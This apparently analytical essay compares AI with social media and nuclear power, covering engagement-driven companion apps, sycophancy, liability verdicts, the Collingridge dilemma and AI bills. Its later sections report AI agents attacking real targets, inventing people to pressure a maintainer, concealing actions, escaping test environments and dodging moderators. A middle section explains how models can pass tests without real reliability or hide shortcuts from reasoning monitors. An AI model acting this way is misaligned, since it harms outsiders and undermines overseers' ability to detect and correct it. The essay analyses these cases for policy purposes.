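Virality is less relevant to chatbots, because most conversations are private and answers do not spread by provoking strangers. Lock-in also works differently, because people who leave a chatbot lose only the information it has stored about them, not contact with friends who stay, as they would on leaving Facebook. Schneier and Sanders recommend rules that let people take their information to a rival, and these could therefore reduce lock-in more for chatbots than for social networks.

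Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, are the AI systems most like social media. In 2023 Robert Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research, which runs one such app, described training a model to predict which replies would keep users talking. The app used the model's scores to choose what its characters said, much as social media feeds use predicted engagement to rank posts. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70 percent longer and more people returned.

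*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examines how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. More than a third of the replies in the sample used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In experiments, these tactics kept people talking longer, partly out of curiosity or anger but not enjoyment.

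Many young people now turn to AI for conversation and advice. Cheng and colleagues cite two surveys from 2025. In one, nearly a third of American teenagers said they had had "serious conversations" with an AI instead of a person. In the other, nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice.

Surveys like these cannot show whether AI companions cause loneliness or attract people who are already lonely. Researchers have argued for a decade over the same question in studies of teenagers and social media. They could do better this time by running long experiments while many young people still have no AI companion to give up.

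### When customers pay for finished work

AI companies also earn money from businesses that pay for working software, correct accounts and answered customer enquiries, a source of income that social media never developed on the same scale. A company that buys a program does not care whether the model praised its idea. Even among individual subscribers, longer conversations are not always good for the seller, because an extra hour with a chatbot on a fixed monthly fee mostly adds to computing costs, whereas an extra hour on Facebook brings in advertising money.

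Relying on subscriptions rather than advertising is a real difference from social media, but most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and a subscription company still needs its customers to renew. Gürsun, in *Three Lessons from the Social Media Era for the Age of AI*, warns that systems tuned for satisfaction and retention will drift towards answers that soothe or convince people. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of tempting feeds, the company has no advertisers and still misreads what its users want.

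Developers can also measure sycophancy and train against it. The differences between models in *SPINE* suggest that sycophancy is not inevitable, and OpenAI added tests for it within weeks of its mistake. But Facebook could measure many of its problems too, and it often weakened fixes that reduced user activity. Tests will help most at companies willing to accept a less popular model if it is more honest. They also need to cover vulnerable users separately, because the model that Williams and colleagues trained passed the general tests.

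Paying for results does not remove the problem of proxies, even when no one's attention or vanity is involved, because someone still has to measure the results. A customer who wants reliable software may accept a program that passes a set of tests, and an AI agent can learn to pass the tests without making the program reliable.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check it for such shortcuts. If developers also penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned a shortcut, the model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many without mentioning them. Developers could not tell which had happened from the written reasoning alone.

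The booking experiment went wrong in much the same way, when filtering out false claims taught the model a subtler way to avoid bad ratings. Developers who don't train on a model's reasoning can still read it for signs of cheating. If they train the model not to show those signs, it may keep cheating without showing them. Businesses that buy AI work have a similar reason to keep some of their checks secret, so that developers can't train models to pass them.

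## When to regulate, judged by social media and nuclear power

OpenAI took a few days to withdraw an update that flattered its users, but an American jury first held social media companies liable for addictive design in 2026, almost twenty years after Facebook opened to the public. Many people conclude that governments waited too long to regulate social media and should regulate AI sooner. Others think strict rules held back nuclear power, which they consider a safe source of energy. Both complaints are partly right, although Congress passed its most important law on social media very early, and American nuclear power got many of its rules late.

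### The control dilemma

The British technology scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown. By the time the effects are known, people have built businesses, habits and infrastructure around it, which makes it hard to change. This problem is now called the control dilemma, or the Collingridge dilemma.

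Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. Most of that work concerned how to respond to the dilemma. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much. He wanted decision-makers to prefer choices whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. He called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. When the control cost is unknown, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if they prove wrong. He also advised keeping several technologies in use and continuing to examine the established ones.

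Collingridge listed four signs that a technology will be hard to correct: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure. Nuclear power was one of his main examples. A company that finds a serious fault in the third of a hundred planned wind turbines can change the other 97, but one that finds a serious fault in a half-built reactor has to tear out finished work or abandon the project.

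Collingridge's advice has gaps. Genus and Stirling note that he wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or give them influence over powerful companies. He also thought that society should avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps, which is little help when a rival is already taking a large step. He recognised, however, that competition makes the problem worse, because competitors try to improve the same product and stop looking for alternatives.

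### The law that came before social media

Congress made its most important decision about social media in 1996, a year before SixDegrees launched. By then, one American court had found that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory post because it did not review what users wrote. Another had found that its competitor Prodigy could be liable because it removed some offensive posts, which made it resemble a publisher. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all.

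Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act removed that incentive. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posted, and it lets a service remove material in good faith without becoming liable. It has exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking. Courts have read the protection broadly. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that it covered Facebook's recommendations as well as the posts themselves. In 2023 the Supreme Court decided a similar case about YouTube without ruling on Section 230.

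Lawyers eventually got round the law by suing over the design of a service instead of what its users posted. An early success involved a Snapchat filter that showed how fast a user was moving. In 2017, three young men died in a car crash after one of them had used the filter at more than 100 miles an hour. Their parents argued that it encouraged speeding, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let the case proceed because the claim did not depend on what anybody had posted. Lawyers have since used the same approach to challenge endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, and notifications.

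The distinction between design and content is useful but imprecise. Endless scrolling through boring posts would harm nobody, so a company can plausibly argue that the posts caused any injury. The families can answer that the company chose to remove every natural stopping point, whatever the posts were about. Ranking is harder to classify than scrolling because the software chooses which posts each person sees.

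### The verdicts of March 2026

The first of these cases to reach a verdict was tried in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said the two services had addicted her and worsened her depression. Meta blamed her difficult home life, and Google, which owns YouTube, said YouTube was not a social network. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The judge told jurors they could not hold the companies responsible for the content of posts and videos.

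On 25 March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and Google was a substantial cause of her harm. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to Google. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360 reported in *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) and its report on YouTube's appeal. Higher courts may have to decide how much of a product's design Section 230 protects.

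Meta's share of the damages is $4.2 million, which it earns in about eleven minutes at its 2025 rate of roughly $200 billion a year. But thousands of similar claims are pending. If 3,000 ended the same way, the total would be $18 billion, enough to make a company reconsider a profitable feature. That is far from certain, because juries will disagree and the appeals could succeed.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The state's attorney general had accused the company of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children and of failing to protect them from sexual exploitation. The case relied less on addiction than on the difference between what Meta knew and what it told parents.

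Lawsuits are almost bound to come late, because someone has to be harmed before a court can act. K.G.M. began using YouTube about fourteen years before the verdict in her case. But lawsuits have an advantage when a government knows little about a technology, because it need not decide in advance which features are dangerous. The trials also forced the companies to produce internal documents that researchers had been unable to get.

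### Age limits and addictive design

Australia chose a simpler rule. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. Teenagers can still watch some material without an account, and some get past the age checks. The age limit also keeps out 15-year-olds whom social media would have helped, and doesn't make the product safer for people once they turn 16.

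The Australian law is better in Collingridge's terms than it looks. Parliament can repeal it or change the age limit, the law requires a review within two years, and researchers can compare Australian teenagers with those in countries that have no such limit. Because the law applies to everyone under the age limit at once, researchers can also learn what happens when a whole group of friends leaves social media together, which experiments on individuals cannot show.

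The European Union has targeted the design of social media platforms. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, but does not list every feature that might be risky. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act, reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken it. The Commission objected to endless scrolling, automatic play, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and said that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm they might do. TikTok rejected the finding. If the Commission confirms it, it could fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

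### Whether governments acted too late on social media

Governments could have regulated social media sooner, but it is less clear what they should have done. Suppose Congress had responded to Facebook's ranked feed in 2009 by requiring all platforms to show the newest posts first. Guess and colleagues later found that such a feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources. The rule also would not have addressed the harm that Braghieri and his co-authors attribute to Facebook's earliest version, which had no feed. Researchers still dispute how much harm ranking does, so a lawmaker in 2009 could hardly have known which part of the product to restrict.

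Modest rules would have been much easier to justify because they did not depend on a theory of what would go wrong. Congress could have required large platforms to give independent researchers access to their data, keep records of major ranking changes, and introduce new features gradually so that researchers could compare users with and without them. These rules would have helped Congress learn about the effects while the services were still small. Instead, by 2021, lawmakers were relying on documents that Frances Haugen had copied.

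Social media is now hard to change largely for commercial reasons. An engineer can still change a ranking weight in an afternoon, but the company may lose advertising revenue, and publishers and politicians have built their work around the existing system. An early law can become as hard to correct as a technology. Section 230 solved a real problem in 1996, but a large industry then grew up that depended on it, and Congress has amended it significantly only once in thirty years.

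### Why reactors became expensive

Critics of nuclear regulation start with the cost of building reactors. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those ever built. An overnight cost is what a reactor would cost if it could be built in one night, with no interest to pay. American costs rose steeply from the late 1960s. Reactors still unfinished in 1979, when one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, often cost several times as much as earlier ones. Costs rose more slowly in France and fell by about half in South Korea. The researchers concluded that nothing inherent in nuclear technology makes it more expensive over time.

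Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected in 2017 that overnight cost leaves out the interest that builds up during construction, which can be large for slow projects. If a company spreads its spending evenly and borrows at 8 percent, interest adds about 22 percent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 64 percent if the same plant takes twelve. A separate critique, which Stirling co-wrote, also stressed delays and financial risk. The critics also doubted the Korean figures, because the industry had supplied them and outsiders could not check them.

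Overnight cost is a reasonable measure of whether reactors became harder to build, but a poor guide to whether they were worth buying. Even if the Korean figures are too low, American costs rose unusually fast, so something about how Americans built reactors needs explaining.

Many supporters of nuclear power blame regulation for its high cost. American regulators require plant owners to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Jack Devanney, an engineer who wrote *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), argues that this standard has no natural stopping point. In his view, if reactors become cheaper, their owners can afford more protection, so regulators can demand more until nuclear power again costs as much as its competitors.

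The most detailed study of American costs, *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020), gives regulation a smaller role. More than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of a containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. In recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

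Regulation and poor management are harder to separate than these categories suggest. Unproductive labour in the accounts includes time workers spend waiting for an inspector or rebuilding a pipe because a rule has changed. But some recent failures are hard to blame on regulators. At Vogtle, in Georgia, the builders started two reactors before the detailed design was complete, had trouble with factory-made parts and finished about seven years late. The cost rose from around $14 billion to about $35 billion. France, which has a different regulator and long experience, took 17 years to build one reactor at Flamanville, at about four times the original budget.

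The economics of nuclear power had also worsened before the accident at Three Mile Island. American utilities had ordered reactors expecting electricity use to keep doubling every ten years, but after the oil crisis of 1973, demand grew much more slowly and interest rates rose. The utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. Collingridge called this planning mistake the "hedging circle", in which suppliers build too much in case demand grows and then treat their own forecasts as a reason to keep building.

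The timing of the rules probably mattered as much as their strictness. In the late 1960s utilities ordered dozens of reactors much larger than any they had operated, and regulators let construction begin before anyone knew how such plants would behave. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at Browns Ferry in Alabama started a fire that disabled many of the plant's safety systems. New rules followed, as they did after Three Mile Island, and companies had to apply them to half-built plants. Fireproofing a cable route costs much more after the concrete has set than at the design stage. In this respect American nuclear power, like social media, suffered from late regulation.

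### How safe nuclear power has been

Critics of strict regulation have a stronger argument when they compare nuclear power with what it replaced. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research site, estimates that coal causes about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03. The nuclear figure includes the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Most of the deaths counted for Fukushima came from the stress and disruption of evacuation, not from radiation.

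Estimates of the deaths from Chernobyl vary widely. Ritchie counts a little over 400, while another group of researchers projected about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065. Nuclear plants had produced roughly 97,000 terawatt-hours by 2021, so adding 16,000 deaths raises nuclear power's rate to about 0.2 deaths per terawatt-hour, still less than a hundredth of coal's.

Strict rules are one reason so few people died, so these figures do not show that regulators could have relaxed the rules safely. But even if looser rules had made nuclear power ten times as deadly, it would still have killed only about one-eightieth as many people as coal for the same electricity. A rule that prevents a small nuclear risk can therefore lead to more deaths overall if it makes a utility burn coal instead.

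This happened in Germany, which shut eight reactors in the months after Fukushima and its last three in April 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data to model how power plants would have run if the reactors closed since 2011 had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. A 2019 version of the paper put the cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, mainly from about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The version published in 2022 put it at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from pollution.

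The estimate assumes that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. That might be wrong, because the phase-out helped win political support for renewable energy. Even so, Germany could have closed coal plants first. The phase-out was very hard to reverse, because closed reactors lose their trained staff and suppliers and are then demolished. Restricting a technology as a precaution can therefore also be a mistake that a government cannot correct.

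### What is still cheap to change in AI

Different parts of AI are at different stages of the control dilemma. Companies replace their leading models every few months, and can change or withdraw any model whose weights they have not released. OpenAI did so with GPT-4o, although it found that users had become attached to the model. Adverts inside chatbots are new enough that a rule about them would disrupt few businesses. Developers can still decide not to train a model on its written reasoning, which keeps the reasoning useful for spotting cheating. Changing course will be harder if the industry comes to depend on methods that make reasoning unreadable.

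Other developments are already hard to undo. Nobody can recall published model weights. Data centres have all four of Collingridge's warning signs, and the companies that borrowed to build them need revenue to repay their lenders. Businesses are reorganising their work around AI agents and may soon lack the staff to work without them. AI companies that use their own models to write code and run experiments may likewise have too few people who understand the work if they later want people to check every step.

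Lawmakers also know more about AI's dangers than the dilemma would suggest. They know of models that broke out of test environments and of warnings from inside the companies. But they disagree about how much worse the problems could become. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways to cope with this: keep rules flexible enough to change with the evidence, or study possible futures before they arrive. Recent laws and bills mostly try to be flexible.

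### The European answer

The European Union's AI Act shows what can go wrong with an early rule. The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, lawmakers had to add a chapter on these models before passing the act in 2024. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the rules on high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

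The added chapter is more adaptable. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

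These powers let the Commission learn about a model and correct a mistake, which is what Collingridge asked for. Their main weakness is that the act largely applies to models that companies put on the European market. A model can do damage during testing, or speed up a company's own research, before any European customer uses it.

### The American bills

The United States has no comparable federal law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for the most advanced models. In June a bipartisan draft in Congress proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Eleven AI bills got through House committees during the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September,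 as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The White House relied on promises from AI companies. At the end of September, six of them signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Such an agreement is quick to make and easy to revise, but a company can abandon it, and an auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient.

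Three stronger bills were before Congress by early December. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
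| When testing or approval comes | Testing before a company uses a model itself or releases it | A licence before release | No licence |
| Safety standards | The government sets them | Approval depends on the licensing system | No binding federal standards |
| Speed of development | The regulator may limit how fast abilities grow | No direct limit | No direct limit |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards solving the problem of learning too late, because evaluators would see a model before the company relied on it. It would also let the regulator require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which could rule out fully automated research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Jacobs's office, describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes".

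Its timetable fits that aim badly. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months. By then, better training methods could have made any computing threshold in the law out of date, as they could a fixed limit on chips. The regulator needs that time to hire evaluators and write standards, so Congress cannot simply remove the delay, but it could fund that work before passing the rest of the bill.

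Leaving room for state laws lets several states try different rules and learn from one another, a benefit Collingridge would have recognised. It also burdens companies. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office supporting the original FRONTIER Act, Representative Scott Peters preferred uniform standards to separate rules in fifty states. The objection about burden is strong for ordinary software but weaker for a few very rich companies that already comply with European law.

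A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have a federal centre track how far AI systems can develop their successors. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, it responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lawmakers can support this without deciding that a slowdown is necessary. If they do nothing and later want a slowdown, nobody may know how to carry it out or check it.

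### The case for waiting and the case for acting early

People who want to delay regulation can point to the AI Act's first draft, which left out the technology that soon mattered most. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, notes that early attempts to regulate the internet sometimes went too far. A bad rule may also protect the largest companies, which can afford lawyers, and delay useful products. If AI improves medical diagnosis, for example, a needless delay will harm patients, much as closing reactors before coal plants harmed Germans.

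People who want to act early reply that waiting also does more harm over time. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, wrote of Congress in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026): "We failed on social media (and still are)." As AI companies become richer and more useful to the economy, they gain more influence over the laws that would restrain them. Hashim (2026) warned in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a weak law could be worse than none for a time because Congress might consider the matter closed, which is a reasonable fear given the history of Section 230.

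How long a mistaken rule would last matters to both sides. Let p be the chance that a danger is real, L the loss that an early rule would then prevent, c the yearly cost of the rule if it turns out to be needless, and y the number of years before lawmakers repeal it. Acting early is worthwhile if:

p × L > (1 − p) × c × y

Suppose p is 10 percent and c is $1 billion. L has to be more than $18 billion if lawmakers repeal a needless rule after two years, and more than $270 billion if they take thirty years, as long as Section 230 has lasted. An expiry date or a compulsory review therefore makes an early rule much easier to justify, even for someone who doubts the danger.

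The sum favours early action most clearly for reporting, outside testing and access for researchers, which cost little and give lawmakers information they lack. It also favours early action against irreversible harms, such as the release of weights that would help someone make a biological weapon, because L is then enormous. Waiting is easier to justify for harms that appear gradually and that companies can fix, such as a mildly sycophantic chatbot, provided that someone outside the company is measuring them.

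A permanent ban on a whole class of AI would need stronger evidence than a temporary limit, just as Germany should have required stronger evidence to dismantle its reactors than to inspect them. But a temporary limit works only if it starts in time. American regulators let companies build large reactors and wrote many of the safety rules afterwards, so the builders had to tear out finished work. An AI company that had to add human oversight after automating its research would face similar costs, and its competitors would urge the government not to impose them.

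## Which lessons carry over to AI

Comparing an AI company that automates its research too soon with a utility that had to tear out finished parts of a reactor is an argument from analogy. Such arguments are easy to make because any two technologies have something in common. Fission and AI both surprised most experts and attracted enormous investment, and pioneers of both won Nobel Prizes, but these similarities don't help predict what AI will do.

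### How an argument from analogy works

The simplest argument from analogy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), has two premises: two things are alike in certain respects, and one of them has some further feature. The conclusion is that the other has that feature too. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid used this form of argument to suggest that other planets might support life, since they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and several have moons. He may have been right, but nothing in his argument connects having a moon with having life.

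An argument from fission or social media to AI needs to supply that connection:

1. The earlier technology had certain features.
2. Those features caused the outcome.
3. AI has the same features.
4. AI has no other feature that would prevent the outcome.
5. AI will therefore probably lead to a similar outcome.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse explained in 1966 why the second step matters so much. She called the likenesses between two things horizontal relations, and the connections between features within one of them vertical relations. For example, the fact that Earth and Mars both have moons is a horizontal relation, while any effect of Earth's moon on life would be a vertical one. Hesse required that the vertical relations be causal and that the two things not differ in any feature essential to the causal connection. Physicists once developed the theory of heat by comparing heat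 to a flowing fluid. By Hesse's rule, the comparison became unacceptable when they discovered that the total amount of heat can change, unlike the amount of fluid.

Counting similarities can even lead to the wrong conclusion. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. The microbes are better evidence for life on Mars 3.5 billion years ago than for life there now, because the planet was probably warmer then and cold hinders life. Yet present-day Mars, which is freezing, resembles Antarctica more closely.

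Hesse's causal rule is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning as they did electricity. He was right, though he knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties with this one. He treated the likenesses as a reason to investigate, writing "Let the experiment be made". Nobody can test a prediction of AI catastrophe by deliberately causing one, so people who argue from history have to rely more on knowing what caused past outcomes.

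AI developers will probably overestimate their rivals, as American officials did in the 1940s and 1950s. Those officials could not see what their rivals were doing and feared coming second, and AI companies are in the same position, so this lesson carries over well. The argument that a treaty could confine advanced AI to a few countries, since only nine have nuclear weapons, does not carry over, however similar the dangers are. Nuclear weapons spread slowly partly because fissile material is hard to make and partly because most governments had no use for a bomb, whereas most governments do want AI.

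### Seven features compared

Each feature in this table shaped what happened with fission or social media, or seems likely to shape what happens with AI.

| | Nuclear fission | Social media | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Governments and closely regulated companies | Private companies | Mostly private companies |
| Scarce input | Fissile material | None that governments can ration | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
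| Ease of copying | Designs are easy to copy, bombs are not | Software is easy to copy, a network of users is not | Anyone with a model's weights can copy it exactly |
| Visibility of harm | Obvious from a bomb, uncertain from low doses of radiation | Slow, scattered and disputed | Obvious in some uses, disputed in others |
| Range of uses | Weapons, electricity, medicine and research | Communication, entertainment and advertising | Most of the economy |
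| Withdrawal | Governments can dismantle weapons but not the knowledge | Companies can change a feed overnight, at a cost | Companies can withdraw private models but not open weights |
| Acting by itself | No | Ranks posts but makes no plans | Agents plan and carry out long tasks |

The atomic scientists' experience offers limited lessons for AI companies because the scientists did not own what they built, while AI companies do (first row). Facebook's drift is a better guide because AI companies also have investors to satisfy and competitors to watch. That would change if governments took over the most advanced AI projects.

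Nuclear weapons need scarce material and AI models are easy to copy, which counts against imitating nuclear non-proliferation closely. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that governments could enforce nuclear controls, at great cost, because weapons depend on a material that is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent for AI, since the main techniques are public and rivals can match the leading models within months. Their argument understates how much limits on chips can slow the first developers of a new ability, but those limits cannot undo the theft or publication of a model. The ease of copying does support the lesson of Los Alamos that developers should expect to lose their secrets.

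People are more likely to act on a harm when it is visible. The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government the danger in a day, but researchers still dispute how social media feeds affect people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast social media with self-driving cars, whose crashes people can trace to a manufacturer. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Social media companies faced no comparable penalty because the harm was hard to attribute to them.

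Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. That seems right, and the two kinds need different treatment. When an AI system crashes a vehicle, courts and customers have something to act on. For a system that slowly makes people more dependent or more certain of themselves, the lesson from social media is that someone has to start measuring those effects before most people use it.

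Because AI has so many uses, the lesson that governments should keep a dangerous technology in a few trusted hands does not carry over to it. The range of uses instead supports separate rules for each use, as electricity has. Whether a company can withdraw an AI system depends on how the company released it, so the lesson of the control dilemma applies most strongly just before a developer publishes a model's weights.

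### Systems that act by themselves

An AI agent, which is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, can make plans, unlike a bomb or a social media feed. Someone gives it a goal, and it takes a step, checks the result and chooses the next step, sometimes for hours. The person who set the goal may not have thought of any of the steps. A bomb explodes when someone sets it off, and a feed can only reorder posts that people have written, whatever its engineers set it to maximise.

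The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes what can go wrong. In July, AISI ran a set of cybersecurity exercises 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

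In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When others challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

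AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no evidence of real harm, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Nine runs in 43 is a poor estimate of how often such a model would misbehave, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. The challenge was hard, and in several runs a mistake in the instructions implied that it had no legitimate solution. This cannot fully explain the behavior, since some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had not been clear to AISI that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

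A model in a simulated exercise might treat everyone it meets as part of the simulation, and AISI could not tell how far this model had done so. In October AISI published a follow-up that replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This makes it less likely that the model attacked because it thought the target was simulated, but does not rule it out, because a model may treat the warning as part of the simulation too. Newer models from Anthropic attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

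OpenAI has had similar trouble with its own agents. In August it disclosed that some had broken into its systems during internal tests and in some cases tried to hide it, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026). Some had escaped restricted test environments and worked with other agents. Others had cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The most serious episode was a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

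In another case, OpenAI's agents reportedly made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that when moderators started deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround where the others could find it. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers who uncovered it inferred that staff had shut the agents down. OpenAI did not disclose the episode at the time. It later said that the incident was similar to ones it had already shared and that it was "past time" to define standards for such reports, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

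OpenAI then began disclosing incidents under a new framework. It disclosed six in September, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), and four more in October, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two incidents as critical but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

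*Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a catalogue kept by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something. The catalogue cannot show how common this behaviour is, because it leaves out tasks that went well and incidents that nobody noticed.

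The agents in AISI's test were trying to solve the challenge they had been given, so the incidents do not show that AI systems have lasting ambitions of their own. Much like a feed ranked for engagement, the agents pursued a proxy objective. "Solve the challenge" stood in for something like "solve it by means we would accept", and the agents pursued the first without keeping to the second. The lesson from social media about proxies applies with more force to agents, because a bad target for a feed produces a badly ordered list of posts, while an agent with a bad target may try anything it can reach.

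Autonomy also weakens some safeguards that worked for fission. Nuclear material stays where people put it, so if inspectors find plutonium missing, someone moved it or measured it wrongly. An inspector checking on an AI agent may be relying on records that the agent can alter. Keeping a dangerous system away from malicious people, the usual remedy for repurposing, would not have helped in AISI's test either, because nobody involved meant harm.

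So far, people have been able to stop these agents once they noticed them. The incidents are good evidence that developers cannot yet rely on their models to stay within limits and often supervise them too loosely. They are much weaker evidence that people will lose control of such systems altogether, which would require agents that can keep working after developers try to shut them down.

### What a loose analogy can still do

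Critics such as AI Frontiers consider the nuclear comparison flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology. Hatz accepts most of the differences they point to but thinks they miss how scholars use the comparison. In her review of 43 works, she found three uses that do not require the technologies to be very similar.

One way to apply earlier cases to AI is to borrow concepts from them. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined theories of nuclear arms races and patent races. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner, and the danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched. These results depend on the model's assumptions about AI, not on what happened in the Cold War.

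A second use is to learn what will fail. The collapse of the Baruch Plan, for instance, is a warning against proposals that would lock in one country's lead. This use depends more on causal knowledge than Hatz suggests. To argue that a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail for AI, one has to know why the original works as well as it does. Someone who blames the Baruch Plan's terms for its collapse also has to explain why Stalin would have accepted better ones.

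The third use is to widen the range of options people will discuss. A world monopoly on dangerous AI research sounds less outlandish once people know that American officials seriously proposed one for atomic energy. The proposal is a reason to consider the idea, though it isn't evidence that it would work.

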